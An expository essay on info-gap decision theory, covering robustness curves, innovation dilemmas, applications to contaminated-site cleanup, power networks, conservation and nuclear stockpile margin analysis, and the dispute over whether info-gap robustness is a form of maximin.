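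Captive breeding of Sumatran rhinos would have looked like a disaster in 1997, but it might not now. A zoo in Cincinnati worked out how the species ovulates, used hormone treatment to sustain a pregnancy, and had its first calf in 2001. In October 2026 two more rhinos were pregnant, though fewer than 80 are thought to remain in the wild, according to *Pregnancies of two Sumatran rhinos raise hope for conservation efforts* (Sufa, 2026). *Dos rinocerontes de Sumatra embarazadas dan esperanza para salvar la especie* (Teletica, 2026) identifies them as Ratu and Delilah. Delilah was born in a sanctuary in 2016. Neither judgement of captive breeding would be much evidence about whether ranking options by robustness is a good rule, because testing the rule would take many decisions.

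### The innovation dilemma

Crossing curves are especially common when one option is new. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) defines an innovation dilemma as a decision in which the decision-maker must meet critical needs, the current practice may or may not be adequate, and the innovation looks much better but is also much more uncertain. Its examples include immunization programmes with uncertain side effects and genetically engineered seeds. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) extends the concept to new attitudes and social ideas, which need not involve technology.

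He starts from two easy cases. The decision-maker should change the current practice if it is clearly unacceptable and keep it if it is clearly good enough. Whether to change depends on what she needs, so neither "always try to improve" nor "if it works, leave it alone" is right in general.

He supports this with an argument about probability. Suppose she knows exactly what the current practice will deliver. If that meets the requirement, keeping the practice is certain to succeed, so no innovation can be more likely to succeed. If it doesn't, keeping the practice is certain to fail, so the innovation is at least as likely to succeed. She therefore doesn't need to know any probabilities for the innovation to choose the option that is at least as likely to succeed as the other.

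The argument is valid, but it depends on treating all failures as equally bad. Suppose a farmer needs 5 tonnes of grain per hectare and knows that her usual seed will yield 4.9. A new seed might yield 7 tonnes or nothing at all. By Ben-Haim's argument, she should plant the new seed. That makes sense if she would lose the farm with any yield below 5 tonnes, but it is a bad gamble if 4.9 tonnes would only make a loan payment slightly late. A decision-maker should check that missing the requirement narrowly is about as bad as missing it badly. If it is not, she can also compare the options' robustness for a lower requirement, such as the yield below which the farmer would lose her farm.

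The argument also assumes that the current practice has a known result. When both options are uncertain, Ben-Haim expects the more robust one to be more likely to succeed in many situations, but not all. Whether robustness tracks the chance of success is a separate dispute about how analysts measure errors.

Captive breeding in the 1980s looks like an innovation of this kind. It promised the most, but people knew little about how the animals reproduced. Regan and colleagues' model leaves out this difference in knowledge because it applies the same fractional error to all the options. The reserve is more robust in the model because its survival chances vary less from one cause of decline to another. Captive breeding has a survival chance of 0.9 against poaching but only 0.01 against demographic accidents, so its overall chance falls more when the probabilities of the causes shift.

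Suppose instead that the survival chances for captive breeding could be wrong by twice the fraction that applies to everything else. The worst expected value for captive breeding becomes (1 − 2h)(0.195 − 0.185h), and the reserve overtakes it at h ≈ 0.17 instead of 0.41. The reserve is then the more robust option for any requirement below about 0.11. This crossing is close to the one in the published paper but does not explain it, since the paper states a single h for every number. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much less was known about captive breeding than about reserves, and the analyst has to put that judgement into the model.

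The decision-maker may also have more than two choices. Ben-Haim presents the dilemma as having to decide before understanding arrives, but she can often try an innovation on a small scale first, as a farmer does by planting one field with a new seed. A trial is a separate option with its own curve. Its main benefit is what she learns from it, which a comparison of one-off results leaves out. For the rhinos, a smaller capture programme might have exposed the breeding problem with fewer animals lost. Ben-Haim (2025) describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma in *Info-Gap Theory* as "never unambiguous".

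### How much robustness is enough

Comparing curves shows which option is most robust, but even that option may be too fragile. In the rhino case, captive breeding is the most robust option at a requirement of 0.12, yet a 22% error in the numbers could make it miss that requirement. Few people would find that margin reassuring, because the numbers are rough guesses.

Info-gap theory does not set a minimum acceptable robustness, because Ben-Haim leaves that to the decision-maker's values. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Value Judgements*, notes that users of probability must similarly decide whether, say, a 99% chance of success is enough. He also denies that an absolute scale of robustness exists. To help judge how much robustness is enough, he suggests prior experience, comparison with a typical value, and the severity of the consequences. All three work by analogy, which he says is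 not proof.

Prior experience is the most familiar guide to how much robustness is enough. If an existing system has performed well and a new one resembles it and has about the same robustness, the new system is probably robust enough. Engineers reason like this when they keep a safety factor that has served them well on similar structures. But the existing system may have performed well only because the errors were small. A hundred bridges that can each tolerate a load 50% above its estimate may all be standing because no load was ever more than 10% above its estimate. Engineers could then learn little from those bridges about a new kind of bridge whose load could be 60% above its estimate. There may also be nothing similar to compare a truly new system with.

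The analyst can also divide the robustness by a typical value of the uncertain quantity. For the 4-metre beam, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio much greater than 1 means that only loads very different from the estimate can cause failure, which Ben-Haim takes as a sign that the system is plausibly reliable. A ratio much smaller than 1 suggests that the system is risky.

The division removes the units, which helps when two info-gap models measure error differently. For the model that limits the squared deviation along the beam, the robustness was 866 newtons per square root of a metre. Dividing by the estimated load times the square root of the beam's length gives 0.43, so the beam can tolerate a root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average along its length, of 43% of the estimated load. This can be compared with the 50% that the beam tolerates at every point, although one is an average error and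 the other a maximum.

This test is useless for the rhinos because every survival chance in the model can fall to zero at h = 1, so no option can have a robustness above 1 for any positive requirement. A ratio of 0.6 might be quite good on that scale but poor on another.

The reasoning behind the ratio uses some judgement of likelihood to get from a robustness value to confidence in a design, even though the calculation does not. Ben-Haim argues that failure seems rare because loads far from the estimate seem rare, which is a claim about probability. This is a difficulty for an analyst who turned to info-gap theory because she did not trust her probabilities. She may still reasonably have a rough belief that a doubled load would be unusual, without being able to name a distribution.

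The severity of the consequences helps a decision-maker judge how much a difference in robustness matters. In Ben-Haim's example, she is choosing how to treat a piece of land, for instance with fertilizer. She picks two levels of benefit that she already understands as "high" and "low" and reads off the robustness curve how much robustness she gains by accepting the low one. She then regards any other change that adds the same robustness, such as using more fertilizer, as equally significant.

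In the rhino example, suppose a manager considers the difference between survival chances of 0.12 and 0.07 substantial. On the reserve's curve, accepting 0.07 instead of 0.12 raises robustness from 0.11 to 0.41, a gain of 0.30. By that standard, the reserve's lead in robustness over captive breeding when the required survival chance is 0.05 is minor, at about 0.05. But on the captive breeding curve, accepting 0.07 instead of 0.12 gains only 0.19. The standard therefore depends on which curve the manager uses, and it doesn't establish whether a robustness of 0.41 is enough.

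A more direct check is to compare the error a plan can tolerate with the errors that people have good reason to expect. Disagreement among experts gives a useful minimum for the error a plan should tolerate. For the influenza pandemic, a ministry might have planned for 10 million deaths when expert estimates ran from 2 million to over 50 million. If its stockpile would have stayed adequate for errors of up to 50%, the plan could have failed once deaths passed 15 million, well within the range of expert estimates. To cover 50 million, it would have needed to tolerate an error of 400%. Even that would not prove the stockpile adequate, because all the experts could be wrong, but a plan that could fail within the range of their estimates is too fragile. Past forecasts of the same kind can serve the same purpose if someone has recorded how far they missed.

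The judgement should also reflect how much harm failure would do and whether that harm is reversible. For example, the extinction of a species is permanent, whereas a failed seed trial loses one harvest.

Looking at the curves before settling on a requirement helps when people do not know what is achievable, but where the curves cross, it also lets them pick a requirement that makes their preferred option the more robust one. For example, a manager could insist on 0.12 to favour captive breeding or settle for 0.05 to favour a reserve. A requirement is more credible if the people who set it can justify it without mentioning the options, as an engineer can when she bases her limit on the strength of the beam.

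## Uses in engineering, energy and conservation

In some decisions, the law sets the requirement. Water regulators, for example, fix the highest concentration of a pollutant they will accept, and the owner of a contaminated site must decide how much of the pollution to remove.

### Cleaning up a contaminated site

Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, studied a cleanup decision modelled on a real spill at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A contaminant lies in the soil above an aquifer that supplies a town. Digging it out is expensive and can expose workers to it, so the site's managers want to know what fraction q they need to remove.

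The main unknown is the flux I(t), the amount of contaminant that reaches the aquifer each year. It depends on future rain and snowmelt, which are hard to predict from past records. If no contaminant is removed, the nominal estimate starts at 1,000 kg a year per metre of aquifer depth and falls by about 5% a year. Removing half the contaminant halves this estimate. The concentration at a checkpoint 20 metres downstream must never exceed C_c, which the paper gives as 25 kg/m³.

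For the error set, Harp and Vesselinov limit the squared error added up over time, relative to the squared estimate:

$$U(h,\tilde I)=\left\{I(t):\ \frac{\int_0^t [I(\tau)-\tilde I(\tau)]^2\,d\tau}{\int_0^t \tilde I(\tau)^2\,d\tau}\le h^2\right\}$$

Such a set can contain one violent surge or many small ones. The worst error is a surge timed so that as much of it as possible reaches the checkpoint together. If g(τ) is the concentration there τ years after a unit pulse enters the aquifer, and C̃ is the predicted concentration, the robustness at time t is

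$$\hat h(q,t)=\frac{C_c-\tilde C(q,t)}{\sqrt{\int_0^t \tilde I(\tau)^2\,d\tau\ \int_0^t g(\tau)^2\,d\tau}}$$

The numerator is the safety margin, and the denominator is how much the worst error of size 1 would add to the concentration. The site must comply every year, so its robustness is the smallest value of ĥ(q,t) over time.

According to the paper, removing less than about 4% of the contaminant leaves no robustness to error in the prediction, removing 6% allows for an error of 1%, and removing half allows for an error of 39%. A manager who trusted the prediction could remove 5% or 6% and expect to comply, but the analysis shows that almost any unfavourable error would break the limit.

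However, these figures match a limit of 20 kg/m³, not the stated 25. The paper's formula and parameters give a predicted peak concentration of about 21 kg/m³ if nothing is removed, so the site would already comply with a limit of 25.

| Contaminant removed | Published robustness | Recalculated for a limit of 25 kg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5% |
| 6% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 39% | 52% |

The recalculation still favours removing more, but it turns doing nothing from a predicted failure into an option with a modest margin.

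The set limits an average over time, so a robustness of 39% also does not require the flux to stay within 39% of the estimate at every moment. By year 15 the estimated flux has fallen to about half its initial rate, and a set of size 0.39 still includes a year-long surge to about three times that estimate.

The analysis covers only errors in the flux. Harp and Vesselinov treat the groundwater's speed and the contaminant's rate of decay as known, although they acknowledge that information about the groundwater can be very limited. If the contaminant broke down half as fast as they assume, the predicted peak with nothing removed would rise from 21 to about 29 kg/m³. Managers would need to add the decay rate to the info-gap model before relying on any of these margins.

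### Buying and supplying electricity

Info-gap analysis has become routine in research on power systems. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019), in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, sort the studies into three groups by whether the analyst was unsure of the market price, of generation and demand, or of both. The decision-makers studied include retailers, large industrial customers, power producers and owners of storage. The review lists eight families of error sets. One of the most popular is the envelope model used for the beam, in which the profile of relative errors is known.

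In a typical study, the estimate is a forecast and the requirement is to stay within a budget somewhat above the forecast cost. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 MWh of electricity and expects a market price of $50 per MWh, for an expected cost of $50,000. With a budget of $55,000, it can tolerate a market price up to 10% above the forecast. Buying half the electricity under a contract at a fixed $52 per MWh raises the expected cost to $51,000 but is more robust, because the factory can then tolerate a market price up to 16% above the forecast.

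A budget defined as a percentage above the forecast cost is a weaker requirement than a legal limit, because the budget changes whenever the forecast does. Robustness calculated against such a budget is therefore more useful for comparing ways of buying electricity than for measuring safety.

Energy companies also often have years of price, demand and weather data, so their uncertainty is less severe than Ben-Haim's theory assumes. *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks* (Xiong, Boskos and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to choose the shape of the error set. The paper simulates a local network with 33 connection points, solar panels, generators and batteries. An operator has to schedule the generators, batteries and purchases for the next 24 hours before knowing the solar output or the demand, and can make limited adjustments afterwards. The total cost must not exceed $259,635, which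 is 25% above the lowest cost if the forecasts are right.

In the ordinary info-gap version, each value may differ from its forecast by up to the same percentage, and the best plan tolerates differences of up to 18.4%. This allows no difference when the forecast is zero. At one location, the forecast for solar output at 11 o'clock was zero, so the uncertainty set allowed no output, although more than half of the past readings at that hour were above zero.

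Xiong and colleagues replace the percentage with a confidence level. For each hour and each quantity, they use about a year of data to find the shortest range that contains a given share of the likely values. As the confidence level rises, all the ranges widen, but by different amounts, and each may widen more in one direction than the other. The algorithm then searches for the plan that stays within budget at the highest confidence level, which was 69.1%.

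The 69.1% figure is the chance that a single quantity falls inside its range in a given hour, not the chance that the plan stays within budget. If two quantities were independent, both would fall inside their ranges only about 48% of the time. However, a value outside its range would not necessarily break the budget.

The researchers tested the plans on 100 simulated days not used in the planning. They also tested stochastic programming, which minimizes the average cost over a sample of scenarios. Penalty actions in the table are emergency measures that either cut off customers or discard solar power.

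| Method | Planned cost | Average cost of adjustments | Average total cost | Penalty actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary info-gap | $218,217 | $26,564 | $244,781 | 12 |
| Confidence-level info-gap | $223,117 | $10,735 | $233,852 | 0 |
| Stochastic programming | $213,380 | $20,690 | $234,069 | 6 |

Ordinary info-gap analysis did worst on both total cost and penalty actions. Its plan cost more than the stochastic one but gave less protection, because it paid for protection against errors whose pattern did not match the actual ones. This is good evidence that analysts who have data should use them to build the uncertainty set.

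The advantage over stochastic programming is less convincing. The average total costs differed by only $217, or about 0.1%, while the cost of adjustments varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than $9,000. The confidence-level method has a further setting, which controls how errors in different hours combine. The researchers tested six values of this setting on out-of-sample scenarios. The method had a lower total cost than ordinary info-gap analysis at all six values, but a lower total cost than stochastic programming at only two.

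The improved method also depends on probabilities estimated from data, although it uses a range of plausible distributions instead of one. It therefore allows for imperfect statistics, but could not help an operator with no relevant historical data.

### Land, rivers and wildlife

Conservation managers rarely have that much data or a legal limit to work from. Technion's bibliography *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, with abstracts of many info-gap studies, shows how varied their problems are.

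Regulators often handle uncertainty about a chemical's effects by making a cautious assumption at each step. This can protect wildlife well but may cost far more than necessary. Yokomizo, Naito and colleagues (2013) developed an info-gap method for setting effluent limits, which cap the pollution that a factory or treatment plant may discharge. They consider both the cost of reducing emissions and the harm to wildlife, and look for the limit that keeps the outcome acceptable under the largest errors.

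When the requirement covers both treatment cost and harm to wildlife, the strictest limit need not be the most robust. Suppose the total must not exceed 100, and only the estimate of harm is uncertain. A lax limit has a treatment cost of 20 and an estimated harm of 50, so the harm could be 60% above its estimate before the total exceeded 100. With a moderate limit, treatment costs 60 and the estimated harm is 20, so the harm could be 100% above its estimate. With a very strict limit, treatment costs 95 and the estimated harm is 4, which leaves room for only 25%. The moderate limit is the most robust, and the strict one is the least robust because treatment uses nearly the whole allowance. A regulator who considers harm to wildlife worse than an equal financial cost would have to give it more weight or set a separate requirement for it.

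Chisholm and Wintle (2012) compared conserving native vegetation with planting alien pines for timber. The prices of carbon and water were uncertain, and the investment had to earn a minimum return. When both prices could be wrong by the same percentage, conservation was more robust for high required returns and the plantation for low ones. When they assumed the carbon price was much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment.

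A simplified version shows why. Suppose conservation is expected to earn 100, all from water, and the plantation is expected to earn 90, with 50 from carbon and 40 from timber at a known price. If the percentage errors are equal, conservation is more robust when the required return is above 80, and the plantation is more robust when it is lower. If the percentage error in the carbon price can be three times as large as water's, the plantation loses 150 for each unit of h instead of 50, and conservation is more robust at every required return. Chisholm and Wintle conclude that analysts should use whatever they know about the relative errors, or at least justify treating them as equal.

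In other cases, the analysis barely changes the ranking of options. Arnold and colleagues (2014) studied the Kuiseb River in Namibia, which flows only occasionally and supports both people and woodland. They varied the assumptions about future floods and measured the effects on water supply and on the survival of competing plant species. Greater uncertainty worsened both outcomes, especially for the plants, but hardly changed how the management strategies ranked on each objective. The best strategy was to control the strongest competitor among the plants, which also left more groundwater for people. With a result like this, managers can choose a strategy without first predicting future floods.

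For burrowing owls in western Nebraska, the budget affected the choice of management strategy more than uncertainty did. Post van der Burg and colleagues (2014) used field data and models to compare a strategy that maximized the number of owls with one that maximized the number of owls per dollar. The first was better when the budget was above about half the cost of managing every site, and the cheaper actions were better below that. Uncertainty about how the owls would respond did not change the choice when there was enough money, and caused only a slight trade-off between expected numbers and robustness when there was not.

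### Margins for weapons that cannot be tested

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to judge whether ageing warheads would work. They use a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares each margin with an estimate of the error. QMU is separate from info-gap theory but addresses a similar problem.

Goodwin and Juzaitis, in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, set out the method for the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. A warhead works in stages, and each stage has to produce the conditions that the next one needs. For each critical quantity, the laboratories estimate the safety margin M and the uncertainty U in that margin, and calculate a confidence ratio:

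$$\text{confidence ratio}=\frac{M}{U}$$

*Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the margin must be sufficiently larger than the uncertainty. For example, if a stage should release 10 units of energy and the next stage needs at least 7, the margin is 3. With an uncertainty of 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.

In info-gap terms, the robustness of this stage is the margin, 3 units. The laboratories go further than Ben-Haim by dividing the margin by the error they think they might have made. If the ratio is 2, the error could be twice as large as they think before it used up the margin. They can therefore use QMU to judge directly how much robustness is enough, provided that the estimate of U is reasonable.

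That estimate is difficult to make. According to the National Academies, the laboratories began using QMU in 2001 and draw on simulations, experiments without a nuclear explosion, data from past tests and expert judgement. The United States carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, but GAO notes that only a few were designed to collect data on uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package. Much of the evidence has to be extrapolated from other phenomena.

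Even a good estimate of U does not give the chance of failure. Wallstrom (2011), in *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, found that the confidence ratio is not always a good guide to reliability when the uncertainties have long tails, meaning very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose U is two standard deviations and the ratio is 2, so failure requires an error of four standard deviations in the wrong direction. The chance of such an error is about 3 in 100,000 under a normal distribution, but about 3 in 1,000 under a common long-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

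Outside reviewers have generally supported the method. After a review that began in 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, called it highly promising but unfinished. A later committee of the National Academies, in *Use of the QMU Methodology*, judged it "a sound and valuable framework" but thought it was not enough on its own to certify a warhead. The committee considered the ratio most useful for tracking a weapon over time. This is sensible, because an error that affects every year's estimate equally can distort the ratio without hiding a decline.

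The same National Academies committee found that the laboratories defined some of the terms differently, and it had seen no laboratory try to compare the competing ways of estimating uncertainty. A ratio of 2 at one laboratory might not mean the same as a ratio of 2 at another. In *Imprecise Probability Methods for Weapons UQ*, Picard and Vander Wiel proposed using ranges of probabilities to represent expert knowledge at Los Alamos, because a single assumed distribution can mislead.

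In *QMU and the RRW Program*, the committee examined a planned replacement warhead and concluded that any design certified without testing would have to stay close to designs that had already been tested. A calculated margin is trustworthy only where the simulation has some connection to experiments, and a large calculated margin for a very different warhead could result from an error in the simulation.

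Info-gap analysis is used more directly to check the simulations themselves. In *Info-gap robustness for the correlation of tests and simulations*, Hemez and Ben-Haim (2004) applied it to an impact experiment at Los Alamos. Technicians mounted a steel cylinder on a foam-like pad and dropped both onto a concrete floor. In ten repetitions of one test, the peak acceleration varied by 14%. Likely causes included a slight tilt on landing and the tightness of the bolts, which nobody had measured.

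Here the requirement is the largest acceptable mismatch between the simulation and the measurements. The robustness is how far the unmeasured conditions can vary before the mismatch exceeds this limit. Hemez and Ben-Haim argue that a simulation with high robustness is more likely to represent the real physics, since its match to the measurements does not depend on a lucky guess about the bolts.

The argument has some merit, but a simulation can also be robust because the measured quantity hardly depends on the uncertain conditions. It would then match this test however the bolts behaved, but might still be wrong about a harder impact or a different pad. The method is also slow, because each run took about ten minutes on a single processor and finding the worst case takes many runs.

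### Evidence from outcomes

These studies show that analysts can apply info-gap methods to many kinds of decision, and that the results sometimes change which option looks best. But the studies compared options in models, including the 100 simulated days on the power network, so they do not show that people who follow the advice get better results.

An early review counted more than 20 info-gap studies in ecology. McCarthy, who had co-written several such studies, later pointed out in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014) that nobody had yet examined whether the models behind quantitative methods are accurate enough for conservation decisions. He wrote that empirical evidence on how well these methods account for uncertainty would be "extremely valuable". His point also applies to probabilistic methods, so the missing evidence is not a reason to prefer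 them to info-gap analysis.

Good evidence on info-gap analysis would require many similar decisions, some made with it and some without, and a record of which ones met their requirements. Power networks are a promising place to collect this evidence because operators plan every day and quickly learn what their plans cost. Suppose plans exceed the budget on 12% of days with one method and 6% with another. An operator would need about 350 days with each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

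## Whether info-gap analysis is a form of worst-case analysis

An analyst finds an option's robustness by searching one set after another for the worst result. Maximin ranks options by their worst result in a set, so the two methods look closely related. But in the 2006 edition of his book, Ben-Haim calls info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty" and denies that maximizing robustness is a worst-case analysis. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has disputed both statements since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proved that info-gap robustness is maximin with an unusual payoff.

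### Robustness as a maximin problem

Decision theorists often describe maximin as a game. The decision-maker chooses an option, and then an imagined opponent, Nature, picks the conditions that are worst for that option. In Sniedovich's version, the decision-maker chooses both an option d and a horizon h. In effect, she claims that the option will meet the requirement for every error up to h. Nature then searches the set U(h, ũ) for a value that proves her wrong. Her payoff is h if the option meets the requirement at the value Nature picks, and zero if it does not:

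$$f(d,h,u)=\begin{cases}h & \text{if } R(d,u)\ge r_c\\ 0 & \text{if } R(d,u)<r_c\end{cases}$$

For a given option and value of h, the lowest payoff over U(h, ũ) is h if the option meets the requirement everywhere in that set, and zero if it fails at even one point.

Now let the decision-maker vary h. A bigger claim pays more as long as it is true. Because the sets are nested, her claim is true up to the option's robustness and false beyond it, so the best payoff she can secure with option d is exactly ĥ(d, r_c). If she also varies d, she ends up with the most robust option:

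$$\max_{d,\;h\ge 0}\ \min_{u\in U(h,\tilde u)} f(d,h,u)=\max_d\ \hat h(d,r_c)$$

For the 4-metre beam, the estimated load is 1,000 N/m and the moment must not exceed 3,000 N·m. If the engineer claims h = 400 N/m, the worst load Nature can choose is 1,400 N/m, which produces a moment of 2,800 N·m. The beam holds and her payoff is 400. If she claims 600 N/m, Nature chooses 1,600 N/m, the moment reaches 3,200 N·m and her payoff is zero. Her best claim is 500 N/m, the robustness found earlier.

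Nature's choices in this game depend on h, whereas Wald's rule uses a single fixed set, but Sniedovich rightly calls this difference a technicality. The set can be fixed by letting Nature pick any value and making the payoff h whenever that value lies outside U(h, ũ). Nature then gains nothing by picking a value outside U(h, ũ), so the answer stays the same.

Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, replaces the payoff of zero with minus infinity and proves more generally that any problem of maximizing a quantity, subject to a constraint that must hold for every value in a set, is a maximin problem "in disguise". This class is very broad, so knowing that a method belongs to it tells us fairly little about the method. Even picking the largest number from a list is a maximin problem in which Nature has only one possible move. But Nature's move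 matters in info-gap analysis, because finding the worst value in each set is the main part of the calculation.

### The stability radius

Sniedovich also argues that robustness is an older concept under a new name. The stability radius of a system is the size of the largest ball around its nominal condition within which the system stays stable:

$$\rho(\tilde u)=\max\{\rho\ge 0:\ \text{the system is stable at every } u\in B(\rho,\tilde u)\}$$

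Here the ball B(ρ, ũ) contains every condition within a distance ρ of ũ. If "stable" means "meets the requirement" and the sets U(h, ũ) serve as the balls, this is the definition of robustness. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) presents the two models as equivalent.

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, collects earlier uses of the term "radius of stability". The oldest, from 1957, refers to the radius beyond which external forces sweep stars away. This is a physical distance, so it shares little with info-gap theory beyond the name. A 1962 paper on numerical methods is closer, since it uses the term for the radius of the largest circle within which a formula remains stable. In 1987 Zlobec wrote that the radius shows how far one can strain an engineering or economic system before it begins to break down, which is almost exactly what Ben-Haim asks about a beam.

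The stability radius also lets us picture robustness as the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. For the beam, the nearest failure is a load just above 1,500 N/m along its whole length. Info-gap sets may widen more in one direction than in another, so they need not be balls in the ordinary sense. But an analyst can still define the distance to any value as the smallest h whose set contains it. Robustness is then the distance to the nearest value at which the option fails.

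Opportuneness is the smallest distance from the estimate at which a windfall is possible. Sniedovich classifies it as a minimin problem, in which Nature helps the decision-maker instead of opposing her.

### How the two rules can choose differently

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, accepts that min-max methods and robust satisficing both address the lack of reliable probabilities when extreme events are possible. But he argues that a min-max analyst has to state the greatest possible error, which is a claim about the world, whereas a robust satisficer asks only how much error an option can tolerate, which implies nothing about how large the error is. He adds that people usually know least about extremes, so a decision based on a supposed worst case may guard against the wrong event. Min-max also improves the worst result without requiring that it be good enough.

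He also argues that info-gap models usually have no worst case, because the sets grow without limit. This argument fails because Sniedovich's construction only needs a worst case within each set, which the definition of robustness needs too. Sniedovich's own reply is that a quantity can have a worst value over an unlimited range. The sine function, for example, never falls below −1. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument for the beam, where a heavier load is always worse.

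Ben-Haim's best argument is that info-gap analysis and worst-case analysis can recommend different options. Suppose a clinic is choosing a back-up battery to supply power for 7 hours, the time it takes to get fuel for its generator. If the error in the clinic's estimates is no larger than h, battery A will last at least 8 − h hours and battery B at least 10 − 2h hours. The clinic knows that h cannot exceed 3.

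At h = 3, battery A guarantees 5 hours and battery B guarantees 4, so maximin selects A. The clinic needs 7 hours, which neither battery guarantees at h = 3. Battery A guarantees 7 hours for errors up to 1, and battery B for errors up to 1.5, so robust satisficing selects B.

The better choice depends on what happens when the power fails early. If patients cannot survive any gap before the generator starts, 5 hours is no better than 4, and the clinic should prefer the battery that lasts 7 hours under more conditions. If staff can move patients to another hospital while the power lasts, an extra hour in the worst case could save lives, which favours A.

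The guarantees are equal at h = 2, where both batteries are sure to last 6 hours. Whether the rules agree depends on which side of this crossing the known horizon and the requirement lie:

| | Requirement below 6 hours | Requirement between 6 and 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Known horizon below 2 | Maximin selects B, robust satisficing selects A | Both select B |
| Known horizon above 2 | Both select A | Maximin selects A, robust satisficing selects B |

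Ben-Haim writes that the rules agree whenever the requirement is below the crossing, but the table shows that the known horizon must also be above the crossing. Suppose the clinic needs only 5 hours and knows that h cannot exceed 1. Robust satisficing selects A because its robustness is 3 and B's is 2.5. But both batteries are certain to last 5 hours, and A's extra robustness covers only errors that the clinic knows are impossible. Battery B is the better purchase because it guarantees 8 hours instead of 7. A decision-maker who knows a limit on the error should therefore use it. If she stops the info-gap sets at h = 1, both batteries meet the 5-hour requirement throughout, and she needs another way to choose between them.

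### Why both sides can be right

In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, Sniedovich (2008) answers an earlier version of the argument by Ben-Haim and Lior Davidovitch. They compared robust satisficing with a minimax model that fixes the horizon in advance and leaves out the requirement. Sniedovich objects that this is only one of many possible models, and the wrong one for the comparison. He likens their approach to searching for kangaroos in downtown Melbourne, finding none, and concluding that there are none in Australia.

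Sniedovich's objection is sound. Ben-Haim's example shows that robust satisficing differs from maximin with a fixed horizon, but Sniedovich claims only that robust satisficing is one kind of maximin. In his version, a claim about battery A can score at most 1 and a claim about battery B can score 1.5, so maximin selects B. Robust satisficing also selects B, and the two always agree because they are the same calculation.

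In the usual form of maximin, the clinic fixes the horizon of uncertainty and maximizes the hours of power it can guarantee, whereas in robust satisficing it fixes the hours it needs and maximizes the horizon. Sniedovich is right that robust satisficing has the mathematical form of maximin, and Ben-Haim is right that the decision-maker has to supply different information and may get different advice.

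Ben-Haim concedes that either rule can always be used to describe choices made with the other. An economist who saw the clinic buy battery B could explain the purchase by supposing that the clinic used maximin and believed the error could not exceed 1.5, because at that horizon B guarantees 7 hours and A only 6.5. If the clinic had instead used maximin with a horizon of 3 and bought A, the economist could explain the choice as robust satisficing with a requirement of 5 hours, for which A has a robustness of 3 and B of 2.5.

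However, Ben-Haim points out that the clinic cannot adjust its own beliefs in this way. If it thinks the error could be as large as 3, it should not assume 1.5 just to make the guaranteed result acceptable. The programme of a 2010 workshop on info-gap theory in Durham summed up his position as "observational equivalence and behavioral difference". Sniedovich, in *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, dismisses the phrase as a diversion from the proof. The distinction is real for anyone making a decision, but it does not answer the proof. The economist has to know the robustness of B before choosing a horizon that makes maximin fit, whereas in Sniedovich's construction the calculation produces the horizon.

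The proof itself is hardly disputed. According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim has said publicly at least twice that it is mathematically correct. Bryan Beresford-Smith and Colin Thompson, who had used info-gap theory to manage investments, accepted the formal equivalence in 2009.

In practice, the choice between robust satisficing and maximin depends on whether the decision-maker can better justify fixing a performance requirement or a worst case. A water regulator may have a legal limit but no idea how wrong a forecast could be, which suits robust satisficing. Maximin suits an engineer designing the supports of a water tank, who knows that the tank cannot be more than full but may have no sharp requirement beyond making the supports as strong as the budget allows.

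### What the dispute settles

Ben-Haim was wrong to claim that info-gap analysis is radically new. He said it differed from other theories because it models uncertainty without probabilities, but Wald's maximin rule had done that decades earlier. Sniedovich also notes that neither edition of Ben-Haim's main book discusses Wald's rule, a serious omission given Ben-Haim's claim that his theory differs from every existing one. Ben-Haim's contribution is better seen as a way of using worst-case analysis, built around requirements and robustness curves.

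The connection also lets analysts use tools from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that work for every value in a given set and relies heavily on maximin. Ben-Haim agrees that maximin algorithms can often calculate robustness. For example, an analyst can fix h, use a maximin algorithm to find the best guaranteed result, and compare it with the requirement. If the result is good enough, she tries a larger h, and if not, a smaller one.

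For the clinic's requirement of 7 hours, she might start with the range from 0 to 3 and try the midpoint, h = 1.5. Battery B guarantees exactly 7 hours at that value, so it passes. At h = 2.25 the best guarantee is 5.75 hours, which fails, so the robustness lies between 1.5 and 2.25. Each further trial halves the range, and ten more would locate the robustness to within 0.001. But each trial may be hard to compute. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, warns that no general-purpose algorithm exists for these problems, and that adding requirements can make a manageable problem intractable.

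Info-gap analysis is a worst-case method within each set, so it shares the main weakness of such methods, excessive caution. Decision theorists have long known that maximin can be too pessimistic and have proposed alternatives such as minimax regret, which judges an option by how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Sniedovich complains that the info-gap literature rarely discusses the problem.

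Whether info-gap analysis counts as worst-case analysis does not settle whether it is suitable for severe uncertainty. Sniedovich does not object to its use of maximin, which he considers a respectable way to handle such problems. His main objection is that the analysis is local, because it tests options only around one estimate.

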